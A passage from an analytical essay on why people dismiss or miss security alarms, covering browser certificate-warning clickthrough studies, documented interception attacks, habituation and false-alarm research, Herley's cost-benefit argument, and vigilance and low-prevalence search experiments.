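Another cause was that Chrome did not let users click through warnings for some of the most sensitive sites. It had a built-in list of sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, that it blocked outright if the certificate failed. Such blocks made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's, and the clickthrough rates exclude them. Firefox users therefore had to decide more often about sites where people are likely to be cautious, which alone would make their clickthrough rate lower. If Chrome users would always have turned back from those sites, this could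 explain up to 15 of the 37 points.

Firefox also saved a user's decision to accept a certificate, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site with a bad certificate and visits a second such site nine times. Firefox would show two warnings and the user would click through one, a clickthrough rate of 50%. Chrome would show ten and the user would click through nine, a rate of 90%, even though the user behaved the same way in both browsers. The researchers had not measured how often people returned to such sites, so they could not say how much of the gap this explained. Repeated warnings might also have made Chrome's users less attentive.

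The last possibility is that the two browsers attracted different people. Akhawe and Felt thought this could account for only a few percentage points of the gap, since a difference between the users should also have affected how they responded to malware and phishing warnings.

These causes overlap, and nobody can calculate their combined effect from the published data. But they are a reason not to compare two review systems by the share of alarms that people dismiss, because that share depends on which cases a system blocks by itself and whether it raises an alarm about the same case twice, as well as on how carefully people decide.

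### Why turning back is not the same as catching an attack

The adherence rate is the share of warnings at which people turn back. It was 67% for Firefox's certificate warning, but that figure can't show that the warning would protect two-thirds of people from an attack. Nearly all the certificate warnings that Akhawe and Felt counted must have been false, and they had no way of telling which ones were.

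Let q be the share of warnings that are real. The overall clickthrough rate is then a weighted average:

overall rate = q × (rate at real warnings) + (1 − q) × (rate at false warnings)

If one in a million connections is attacked, as assumed earlier, and the false alarm rate is the one measured in 2012, then q is 1 in 15,401, and about 1,085 of Chrome's 16.7 million certificate warnings would have been real. The overall clickthrough rate would have been only 0.0065 percentage points lower if all 1,085 of those users had turned back than if all had continued. That difference is too small to show in the published rate of 70.2%, which is given to one decimal place, so we can't tell from it whether users stopped all of the attacks or none of them.

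A larger sample would not help, because real warnings would still be the same tiny fraction of it. The argument also does not depend much on the assumed attack rate. If one warning in 1,000 had been real, the real warnings could have changed the overall rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Estimating a catch rate from adherence requires an assumption about how people decide. The simplest is that users respond only to what the warning page shows. A real attack and a harmless unknown-issuer error produce the same page, so users would turn back equally often at both. Under that assumption, Chrome's warnings would have stopped about 18% of attacks of this type in 2013.

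The true figure could be higher. An attack usually hits a site that has always worked before, and if surprise makes people careful about expired certificates, it should make them careful here too. People might also protect their bank account better than a hobby forum, although the 2009 bank and library results show little sign of it. But users may trust a familiar site enough to assume the warning is a mistake. We can't tell from the field data which effect is stronger.

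Malware and phishing warnings are much more informative on this point. Akhawe and Felt describe nearly all of them as true, because Google's list contained very few harmless sites. The rate at which users heeded these warnings is therefore close to their catch rate for the cases the browser flagged. Users stopped between 77% and 93% of their visits to listed sites, so people can evidently heed an alarm in the middle of another task.

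Within each browser, people dismissed certificate warnings three to five times as often as malware and phishing warnings. This is consistent with people learning which alarms to believe, but doesn't prove it, because the warnings also described different dangers in different words. Chrome users dismissed between 11.2% and 24.9% of malware warnings, depending on the week, while the Firefox rate stayed within a percentage point of its average. Chrome displayed a warning even if a well-known site had only loaded an advertisement from an address on the malware list, whereas Firefox blocked the advertisement without a warning. The researchers believe that Chrome users sometimes trusted the familiar site over the warning. If so, people can also dismiss a true alarm because it seems implausible.

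The laboratory studies have the opposite weakness. Their warnings represented attacks, so the share of participants who turned back is at least an attempt to measure the catch rate, but the danger was staged and the samples were small. In the study by Schechter and colleagues, which came closest to measuring the catch rate, 14 of 22 people withheld the passwords to their own bank accounts.

### What people did in real attacks

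Documented attacks should be the best evidence, but very few have left any record of what users did.

On the evening of 26 January 2013, people in China began reporting certificate warnings when they opened GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese internet censorship, concluded in *China, GitHub and the man-in-the-middle* that someone was intercepting the traffic. No authority that browsers recognised had issued the false certificate, so virtually every browser would have shown a warning. The attack stopped after about an hour.

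GreatFire built a copy of the site with a similar certificate to see what users would have met. In 360 Safe Browser and Internet Explorer 6, which together had about half of the Chinese market, users could continue with one click. The 360 browser then displayed a green tick, as if the certificate were valid. Chrome and Firefox did not let people continue if they had visited GitHub before, but together they had only about 3% of the market, and a blocked user could open another browser.

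GreatFire thought that many users would probably accept such a certificate. That was a judgement about weak warnings, since the group had no data of its own on the attack and relied on a screenshot, social media posts, a copy of the certificate and a recording of network traffic. Netresec's *Forensics of Chinese MITM on GitHub* notes that an anonymous person uploaded the recording. None of this shows how many people saw a warning or what share of them continued. The market shares may not describe the people affected, because programmers don't necessarily use the same browsers as everyone else.

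A later interception of Google searches on CERNET, China's research and education network, also came to light when users complained on social media about certificate warnings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China Launches Man in the Middle Attack Against Google*. So some people do notice a real warning and treat it as a sign that something is wrong. But only the people who complain are easy to find afterwards, because clicking through and logging in as usual leaves no public trace.

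In the 2018 MyEtherWallet attack, the users who clicked through the certificate warning came to light because they lost money. Help Net Security's *MyEtherWallet users robbed after successful DNS hijacking attack* describes the warning as the only sign that the site was fake. According to CoinDesk's *$150K Stolen From MyEtherWallet Users in DNS Server Hijacking* (2018), one victim had noticed the invalid certificate, so at least one of the losses did not happen because the user missed the warning.

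Most other accounts rely on deduction. CryptoSlate's *MyEtherWallet Compromised as Hackers Make Their Way with over $150K* (2018) reports the company's belief that victims had in all likelihood pressed "ignore" when the warning appeared. This is a sound inference from the self-signed certificate, but it is not a count of how many people did so. Kruse (2018), in *Another BGP Hijacking Event Highlights the Importance of MANRS and Routing Security*, writes that "so many users" click through such warnings without reading them, but gives no figure for this attack.

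Calculating a catch rate requires the number of people who saw the warning, and none of these accounts includes it. If 20 people continued, for example, the share who turned back would be half if 40 people had seen the warning and 99.5% if 4,000 had. The stolen $150,000 is consistent with either, since all of it could have come from a few wallets with large balances. Even a complete count of visitors would be hard to interpret, because the company tweeted an alert within 15 minutes of the start, which may have kept some people away.

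Attackers who set off a certificate warning may also be unusually careless. Bates (2018), in *The story about MyEtherWallet.com hijack*, asked other network operators why the thieves had used a self-signed certificate when anyone who controls a site's name records can easily get a signed one. According to Virus Bulletin, attackers had taken over the name records of Fox-IT, a security company, a few months earlier and used them to obtain a valid certificate. Records of what people do at warnings therefore cover only attacks without a valid certificate, and don't show how users fare against attackers who have one.

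Bates also thought the MyEtherWallet thieves would have got further if people had not complained about the warning. Nobody can check this, but it fits the two Chinese cases, where complaints made the interception public. Many people see a browser warning at once, so a few who turn back and complain can alert the rest. In a workplace where one reviewer sees each decision once, there is usually nobody else to report a problem.

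## Why people dismiss warnings

Someone who clicked through the MyEtherWallet warning may have barely looked at it, or may have read it and concluded that the browser was wrong. To raise the catch rate, a browser maker can try to win back faded attention by making the warning harder to overlook. But people who already notice the warning and expect it to be false would still have no reason to believe it.

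People may dismiss warnings because their attention has dulled, or because they have learned that the next warning will probably be false. Both explanations have evidence behind them, but they are hard to separate because a long run of false alarms has both effects.

### Fading attention

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something seen repeatedly without consequence. It requires no decision, and it is often useful. According to Temple University's summary (2017) of work by neuroscientist Brock Kirwan, the brain does not need to devote its full resources to everything.

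Kirwan and other researchers at Brigham Young University looked for habituation to security warnings using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The brain responds less to a picture that appears repeatedly. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) treat this "repetition suppression" as habituation at the level of nerve cells.

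*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, describes the group's earlier experiment, in which people in a scanner viewed warnings repeatedly. Activity in the brain's visual centres dropped sharply by the second exposure and kept falling. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt (2016) sum up the result as less visual processing after one exposure and a large drop after thirteen. A review of the field, *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), adds that the response weakened more for security warnings than for ordinary software. If so, the fact that a warning is about danger does not stop people from getting used to it.

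A person whose visual centres respond less to a warning may still have taken it in, because familiar things take less effort to recognise. A driver who glances at a well-known road sign still knows what is on it. The scans also can't show what people would have done if the warning had interrupted a real login. And people in a scanning session see as many warnings in one sitting as most people would see over months.

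Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, addressed part of the last problem by tracking participants' eye movements and brain activity over a five-day working week. The pattern of habituation held across the week. Attention recovered somewhat between days, when participants saw no warnings, but not enough to offset the overall decline, according to the researchers, quoted in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018).

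*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), by the same group, tested whether behaviour changed too. In a three-week field experiment, people downloaded Android apps and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. Adherence to the warnings fell substantially over that time. This is the best evidence that habituation matters outside the scanner, although people who see many permission warnings and suffer no harm might also conclude that the warnings don't mean much.

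Habituation to certificate warnings may be limited in ordinary use, because most people don't see them very often. In Chrome's 2013 data, browsers that showed any certificate warnings showed one about every nine days on average. *Designing Better Security Warnings* (Mozilla, 2019) reports that 3% of Firefox users see a certificate message on a given day. If attention recovers partly overnight, it might recover almost fully in nine days, but a five-day experiment can't settle that. Some people also saw warnings far more often than average. In 2013 Chrome repeated the warning on every visit, so anyone whose employer ran a site with a bad certificate could have seen the same page every working day.

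Vance, Eargle and colleagues argue in *The Fog of Warnings* that people who have grown used to everyday notifications may also respond less to security warnings, an effect psychologists call generalisation. People see notifications far more often than certificate warnings, so this could explain how someone becomes habituated to a warning page they have seen only a few times.

### The false alarm effect

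The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described a related process in 1984. "Each false alarm reduces the credibility of a warning system," he wrote, in a passage that Weinberger and Felt quote. He expected people to pay less attention to later alerts and to become less willing to protect themselves. Researchers call this the false alarm effect and have long observed it with warnings unrelated to computers.

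People often use the term interchangeably with habituation, but Breznitz was writing about credibility, or whether people believe an alarm. People can become habituated to an alarm that is always right, such as a seat-belt chime, and they can stop believing an alarm after one false report even though they still hear it. In the brain-scan experiments, participants only had to look at repeated pictures, so a loss of belief is unlikely to explain the weaker response at the second viewing.

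Weinberger and Felt cite several studies of computer warnings as evidence of the false alarm effect. In a study that simulated targeted phishing emails, people who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it. One participant explained that it "looked like warnings I see at work which I know to ignore". In a study of warnings about downloading PDF files, 55 of 120 participants mentioned becoming desensitised. Two other studies found that people quickly learned to ignore security messages that appeared for no good reason.

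These studies support both explanations. The participant who had learned at work which warnings to ignore noticed this one and compared it with earlier cases, but wrongly assumed that because it looked similar, it had a similar cause. The 55 people who mentioned desensitisation may have meant that they no longer saw such warnings, or that they no longer believed them.

### How quickly people decide

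In 2013, Akhawe and Felt measured how long Chrome users took to continue or leave after a certificate warning came to the front of the screen. Of those who continued, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. Those who left were slower, with 47% leaving within 3.5 seconds.

At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read six words in 1.5 seconds. Many of the people who clicked through therefore can't have read more than the heading, especially since they also had to move the mouse in that time.

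The times also varied with what was wrong with the certificate:

| Problem with the certificate | Time by which about half had decided | Share of Chrome's certificate warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown issuer | 1.7 seconds | 56.0% |
| Wrong name | 2.2 seconds | 25.0% |
| Expired | 2.7 seconds | 17.6% |

Weinberger and Felt later cited the 1.7-second figure for certificate warnings in general, but it applies only to unknown-issuer errors. People decided faster when the error was more common, which Akhawe and Felt took as a sign of warning fatigue.

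That reading is reasonable, but a well-founded expectation would produce the same pattern. Someone who regularly visits a site whose certificate has an unknown issuer remembers that nothing bad happened last time and can dismiss the warning within a second, whereas an expired certificate comes as a surprise. The timings show that people did not study the warning, but not whether they skipped the text because it no longer registered or because they thought they already knew what it said.

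An experiment from 2006 gives better evidence of inattention, because the researchers asked people afterwards what they had seen. As Akhawe and Felt recount, Dhamija and colleagues asked 22 people to tell real websites from imitations, and showed a certificate warning on the last one. Fifteen quickly clicked through without reading it, and only one participant could later describe what was written in it. The participants knew they were supposed to look for signs of danger, so people at home might have done even worse. However, the warning was a small box over the page, which browsers have since replaced with a full-window page.

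Other behaviour is hard to explain by inattention alone. In 2013, Firefox's confirmation box had an option, ticked by default, to remember the exception permanently. Users unticked it 21.3% of the time that the box opened. Akhawe and Felt suggest that these people were still wary of the site. Someone clicking without thinking would have left it ticked. But the figure covers only people who had already clicked twice to reach the box, so we can infer little from it about those who dismissed Chrome's warning with one click.

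### Herley's case for rejecting security advice

The best-known defence of people who ignore warnings is *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) by Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft. Herley argues that users who reject security advice are neither lazy nor ignorant. Following the advice takes effort every day, while the attacks it guards against are rare and usually cause modest harm.

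Suppose an attack harms a fraction p of users each year and costs each victim an amount H. Advice that lowers this fraction by Δp saves the average user Δp × H. Herley's condition for good advice is that following it should cost less than that:

cost of following the advice < Δp × H

Herley thinks security experts usually ask only whether advice reduces risk at all, which almost any advice does. They leave out the time users spend following it because they treat that time as free. Herley values it at twice the American minimum wage at the time, or $14.50 an hour. At that rate, one hour from each of the 180 million American adults online is worth about $2.6 billion.

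His main worked example is the advice to read web addresses carefully to spot phishing sites. About 0.37% of users fell victim to phishing each year, and he supposes that each victim spent ten hours cleaning up afterwards, so the average user lost 0.0037 × 10 × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year. If reading addresses takes one minute a day, it takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much time as it would save by preventing every attack. For the whole country, that is $15.9 billion of effort to avoid $96 million of clean-up. The advice would be worthwhile only if following it took less than about 0.36 seconds a day.

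Direct financial losses hardly change the result. Herley and a colleague had estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per internet user. Banks usually refunded victims, and federal rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if they reported the loss within two days.

Herley could not do this calculation for certificate warnings because he had no attack rate. He wrote that he knew of "no evidence of a single user being saved from harm" by one, and concluded that, to a good approximation, all certificate errors were false alarms. The first claim is hard to maintain now, because some visitors noticed the warning during the 2018 MyEtherWallet theft and complained, but the approximation still holds.

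Under the attack rate assumed earlier, one certificate warning in 15,401 is real. If turning back takes a user one minute, people spend about 257 hours for each attack they avoid, which is worth about $3,700 at Herley's rate. Turning back is worthwhile only if an attack would cost the user more than this. Continuing therefore looks sensible for someone who is checking a train timetable, or whose bank would refund the money, but not for someone with $10,000 in a cryptocurrency wallet, where no bank can reverse a theft. The attack rate is a guess, and if attacks were ten times as common, the break-even loss would be only about $370. Giving up on a site altogether, however, can be a much greater loss to the user than one minute.

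### Objections to the cost-benefit argument

Herley compares the average user's effort with the average user's loss, but an average can hide very uneven harm. His average loss of 2.22 minutes comes from a few people in every thousand losing ten hours each. One person in 100,000 losing 3,700 hours, nearly two years of full-time work, would give the same average. Most people would give up more to avoid a small risk of ruin than to avoid many small annoyances that add up to the same total.

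Some harms can't be measured in hours. Weinberger and Felt open their paper with an activist for whom a certificate warning may be the last defence against an attacker on the network. If the attacker is a government, the activist could go to prison. Herley acknowledges that the worst case is far worse than the average, by a factor of 1/p, or about 270 for phishing. He therefore advises against frightening everyone with the worst case and recommends aiming education at the people most at risk. That is sensible where those people can be identified, but the visitors to MyEtherWallet had no reason to think they had become a high-risk group for two hours.

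The attack rate may also depend on how people treat warnings. Herley observes that phishing sites in 2009 almost never used certificates, because attackers preferred going without one to risking a warning. If that is right, warnings were already deterring some attackers, a benefit that a count of users saved by a warning would not include. If everybody dismissed certificate warnings, interception would become more profitable and presumably more common. Clicking through might therefore be the right choice for each user but leave users as a whole worse off.

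Herley's argument applies poorly to a reviewer who does not bear the loss. Ukrop, Kraus and Matyas (2020), in *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?*, point out that a browser user who ignores a warning affects only themselves, whereas an IT professional who does so may endanger many other people. Herley adds up effort and harm across everyone, but a clerk who approves loan refusals, or an engineer who accepts a bad certificate on behalf of thousands of customers, saves their own time and leaves the harm to others. Dismissing alarms can therefore be reasonable for them personally even when the total harm far exceeds the effort saved.

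Another problem is that Herley shows that dismissing warnings is sensible, but not that people dismiss them for that reason. He infers users' judgement from their behaviour, reasoning that they reject the advice because they have found it isn't worth the effort. But a user who no longer notices warnings would behave the same way, so researchers have to ask users to find out which explanation is right.

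### Asking people at the moment they decide

In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Reeder, Malkin, Egelman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they responded to real warnings in ordinary browsing. This method, called experience sampling, reaches people while they still remember what they were doing. The researchers asked them why they had heeded or dismissed the warning, which could be about malware, phishing or a certificate.

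People dismissed warnings for many reasons, which depended on the situation. Unlike older studies, this study found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, that stopped people from making good decisions. The researchers concluded that further progress would require clearing up a range of smaller misunderstandings.

Someone might continue past a certificate warning because they know and trust the site, such as their employer's or their own. This is a reason in Herley's sense, since it rests on an estimate of the risk. It is sometimes a good reason, as when a person who set up a home server with a self-signed certificate knows why the warning appears.

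Some people dismiss a certificate warning because they trust the site's reputation. But that reputation is no reassurance when the browser can't confirm that it has reached that site, and every MyEtherWallet victim could have given the same reason. People can therefore reason about a warning and still get it wrong because they misunderstand what the browser has checked.

The reasons people gave in the survey may not be why they clicked through. Someone who clicked through in 1.5 seconds and was then asked why would look for a sensible reply, and "I know this site" is an easy one to find. That reply may be true even if it played no part in the click. Asking immediately reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent this. Habituation is also hard for people to report, since they would have to realise that they had overlooked something, but nearly half of the participants in the PDF study brought up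 desensitisation themselves.

The survey may have changed the behaviour it was meant to record. When Akhawe and Felt recommended experience sampling in 2013, they warned that participants might become more cautious or attentive if they could tell what the study was about. They suggested hiding its purpose by including questions on other browser topics. People who agree to answer questions about a warning are probably more interested in warnings than people who close the survey.

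Still, guessing people's reasons from their behaviour alone can go badly wrong. Weining Yang, Jing Chen and colleagues at Purdue University tested a browser extension that warned people about phishing, and lured participants to fake survey sites. Almost everyone who saw the warning there then typed an incorrect password, but in follow-up interviews the researchers learned that only one of them had done it on purpose. An observer who saw only the behaviour might have concluded that they were testing the site or protecting their real password.

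The survey by Reeder and colleagues conflicts with earlier work, perhaps partly because it was done later. By 2018 both browsers had redesigned their warnings, and Chrome no longer repeated a certificate warning soon after the user dismissed it. Habituation could have been a bigger problem in 2013 than in 2018, in which case both sets of findings would be right.

### Testing the explanations against each other

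The two accounts make different predictions about what would lead more people to turn back.

| Change | If attention has faded | If people expect a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The warning looks different each time | More people turn back | Little effect |
| Weeks pass without a warning | More people turn back | Little effect |
| The user has more to lose | Little effect | More people turn back |
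| Fewer of the alarms are false | More people turn back, because they see fewer warnings | More people turn back, once they learn that alarms are more reliable |

The most useful way to test whether people dismiss warnings by reasoned choice or because their attention fades is to change the warning's appearance, since this doesn't change the chance of a real attack. In a three-week experiment by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, adherence to permission warnings fell much more slowly among people whose warnings varied in appearance. Reasoned choice alone would not predict that difference, which suggests that fading attention caused some of the fall among the others. However, people who have learned that one particular box is always a false alarm may treat a box that looks new as a different warning until they learn that it is a false alarm too. If that were the whole explanation, the advantage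 of varied warnings should disappear as people got to know the variations. It lasted for all three weeks, but the experiment can't show whether it would last for the years that warnings stay in use.

The partial recovery overnight also suggests that people dismiss warnings because they stop paying attention to them, since a night's sleep doesn't normally make people forget that an alarm is unreliable. But that recovery was measured in brain activity and eye movements. A stronger test would compare how often the same people dismiss certificate warnings after short and long gaps between warnings.

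Evidence is mixed on whether people are more careful when they have more to lose. In the Harvard study, people using their own bank accounts were more careful than those playing a role, as would be expected if people dismiss warnings by reasoned choice. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, however, people were hardly more careful at their bank's website than at a library's.

Chrome's figures for different kinds of warning support learned expectation over habituation as the explanation. Over about a month in 2013, browsers that displayed any certificate warnings displayed 3.7 on average, and those that displayed any malware warnings displayed 2.8. People dismissed certificate warnings three times as often, despite this similar exposure. Habituation that had spread from ordinary notifications should have weakened both kinds of warning, since both filled the whole page. The obvious difference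 is that malware warnings were nearly always true. However, the figures cover only one month, and people may have seen many more certificate warnings in earlier years. The two pages also differed in their wording and in how many clicks they required.

These results suggest that habituation affects whether a person pays attention to the warning page at all, and expectation affects what they do after reading it. The experiments show that habituation occurs, but nobody has measured how much of Chrome's high clickthrough rate it caused. Restoring attention would help a user when the page contains something worth noticing, such as an unexpected warning on a bank's site. It would help less when someone reads the whole page, remembers twenty harmless warnings like it, and continues to a familiar site that an attacker is impersonating that day.

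## Failures that raise no alarm

The KLAYswap customers had to notice a failure that their browsers had not flagged. A clerk skimming a day's automated loan decisions has the same task, as does a programmer looking over code that an AI agent wrote.

The evidence on how well people catch failures that raise no alarm comes mostly from psychology laboratories. Browser data can't show this, since a browser records a decision only when it displays a warning. In the laboratory, people catch fewer failures when they have been watching for longer, when failures are rare, and when the automation they oversee has been reliable. Anyone supervising a good automated system is likely to face all three conditions together.

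### Declining detection over a watch

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected less the longer they watched, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) recounts. He then had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double steps. Their performance clearly declined after the first half-hour, an effect now called the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the 75 years of research that followed in *The vigilance decrement*. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so an instruction to stay alert is probably a poor safeguard.

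One explanation is that people get bored and stop trying. Robertson and colleagues proposed something similar in 1997, describing the decline as "mindlessness". Grier, Warm and colleagues tested the idea with questionnaires on mental workload and stress in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003). They concluded that watching is hard work and that people can give only a limited amount of effortful attention.

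In signal detection theory, a catch rate can fall because reviewers' sensitivity has dropped or because their threshold for reporting a failure has risen. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory blamed the threshold, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor blamed sensitivity. Researchers still disagree. According to Klein and Feltmate, a 1970s review found that the threshold consistently became stricter with time, while significant losses of sensitivity were less common and amounted to about 20%. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity had fallen in the vast majority of them.

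Some of those losses may be errors of measurement. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. If their threshold for responding then rises, the catch rate falls but the false alarm rate can barely fall any further, and the standard calculation wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. One group also saw the names of creatures without four legs, which caused enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared responses to the two sorts of animal, they found that the threshold still rose over time, but they found no loss of sensitivity. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the older evidence, and Klein and Feltmate agree that nobody should rule out losses of sensitivity altogether.

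People also sometimes stop paying attention. Someone who daydreams for a minute catches nothing and raises no false alarms, which in the statistics looks like a stricter threshold combined with lower sensitivity. When researchers reanalysed one large data set in a way that allowed for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses rather than lost sensitivity. An employer who knows only that the catch rate fell in the afternoon therefore can't tell whether reviewers need a break, a different incentive or a clearer display. For much the same reason, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticise vigilance research for relying on the catch rate alone.

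These experiments mostly used brief signals that vanished if nobody noticed them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with screening work, in which an image stays up until the reviewer moves on. Watching an automated system run live is more like the radar operator's job, while reviewing a queue of its decisions is screening, where the main difficulty is that bad cases are rare.

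### The best threshold when failures are rare

A falling catch rate can be a sensible adjustment. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 vigilance studies which suggested that people at first expect too many targets, and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. Signal detection theory gives the threshold for reporting a target that they should eventually reach.

Each case offers the reviewer some evidence of failure. Its strength is a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable this evidence is if the case is a real failure than if it is harmless. The reviewer does best by flagging every case whose ratio is above

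β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)]

where p is the base rate. The first bracket is the odds that a case is harmless before anyone has looked at it, and the evidence has to outweigh those odds. The second bracket compares the two possible mistakes. A reviewer who flags a harmless case loses the value of a correct pass and also pays for a false alarm, while one who lets a failure through loses the value of a catch and also pays for a miss. If the two mistakes matter equally, the second bracket is 1, and β is the threshold that makes the largest share of decisions correct.

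Suppose the evidence follows a bell curve for harmless cases and another, equally wide, for failures. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Let d′ be 2, with the harmless average at 0 and the failure average at 2. The likelihood ratio at a point x is then e^(2x − 2). The best threshold is where this ratio equals β, which is at x = 1 + (ln β)/2.

When half of all cases are failures, β is 1 and the threshold is 1, midway between the averages, and about 84% of failures exceed it. When one case in a hundred is a failure, β is 99 and the threshold rises to 3.30, which only about 10% of failures exceed.

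| Base rate | β | Best threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 5.61 | 0.02% | almost 0 |

The reviewer's ability is the same in every row. Among 10,000 cases with 100 failures, a reviewer using the best threshold catches about ten failures and wrongly flags about five harmless cases, making about 95 mistakes. Someone who approved everything without looking would make 100. At this base rate, a reviewer rewarded only for accuracy is therefore hardly worth employing.

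An employer who wants more failures caught can value catches more highly or raise the reviewer's sensitivity. If a miss mattered 99 times as much as a false alarm, β would be 1 again and the catch rate would return to 84%, but the reviewer would also flag about 1,570 harmless cases. With a d′ of 4, a reviewer using the accuracy-maximising threshold catches about 80% of failures even when only one case in a hundred is bad. KLAYswap's customers had a d′ close to zero, so no threshold could have helped them.

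### The prevalence effect

People's thresholds move in the direction the formula predicts, even though nobody computes β at work. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. This increase in misses as targets become rarer is called the prevalence effect. In a follow-up with realistic X-ray images of baggage, the miss rate rose from 20% when half of the bags contained a target to 46% when 2% did.

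Professionals also show the prevalence effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in American security officers, and *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found it in expert mammographers. Banned objects were rare in the first three sets of bags the airport officers searched, common in the fourth and rare again in the last. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* (Hopkin) reports that the officers did better in the fourth set and kept some of that improvement in the last. Practice may have helped, but a change in what they expected to find is the more natural explanation.

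Miss rates can be far higher than this at real checkpoints. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. We can't tell from that figure how many of the misses are due to rarity, because real bags also differ from laboratory pictures in how well items are hidden.

People seem to miss more when a particular kind of target is rare, as well as when targets are rare overall. The phone game *Airport Scanner* asks players to find 78 illegal items in X-rayed bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of these items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them only 27% of the time. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of searches from the game. Players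 had also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, so expectation alone may not explain the gap. Either way, a loan reviewer who is good at spotting the missing documents that come up every week could still overlook an error that turns up once a year.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete summary of the laboratory work, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one were stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large difference for psychology. Sensitivity did not reliably change (0.13 standard deviations, p = 0.27). The true shift in threshold is probably smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies reported more extreme results and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Few of the experiments used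 base rates below 1%, where many real systems operate.

Caruso and colleagues' main finding is that the threshold shifted more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In one experiment on spotting road hazards and another on matching unfamiliar faces, the effect appeared only with this feedback. Being told repeatedly that nothing was there presumably teaches people to expect nothing. Reviewers at work seldom find out whether they were right, so the researchers suspect that the problem is smaller there than in laboratory experiments.

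When people classify ambiguous items one at a time without feedback, they may define a category more broadly as it becomes rarer. A reviewer who did this would flag more harmless cases instead of missing more bad ones.

I would not expect most reviewers to escape the prevalence effect for lack of feedback, though.

 

Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's study, described below, received no alarms and still missed three times as many targets when targets were rare. The experimenters had told them that targets would be rare, and most reviewers also know that failures are rare.

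### Stricter judgement, early stopping or a slip of the hand

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, challenged the idea that people fail to see rare targets. Twenty young adults searched for tools among other objects, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. These were the miss rates:

| Share of pictures with a tool | No correction possible | Correction possible |
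|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, people in the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, nearly as many as the first group. They used the correction key almost only to fix misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool, but had got so used to answering "absent" that they did so too soon.

If Fleck and Mitroff are right, some of what the standard analysis treats as a stricter threshold was people responding too hastily, not requiring more evidence. In the group without corrections, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as tools became rarer. Putting the average catch and false alarm rates into the usual formula gives a d′ of about 3.7 at all three base rates, which is the pattern expected from a pure shift in threshold.

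The shift went further than maximising accuracy would justify. At a d′ of 3.7 and a base rate of 2%, the most accurate threshold would miss about 20% of tools, but people missed 31%. The instructions had also stressed that no tool should get through, which would justify an even lower threshold. However, the experiment was small, with ten people in each group and only 20 tools per person in the rarest condition.

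Haste can't be the whole explanation. Wolfe's group penalised people for answering too fast, and miss rates stayed relatively high, although Fleck and Mitroff replied that the delay may have been too short to break the habit. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes the abstract of another experiment, in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms, as a lower threshold for answering "present" predicts, but they did not give their frequent "present" answers any faster.

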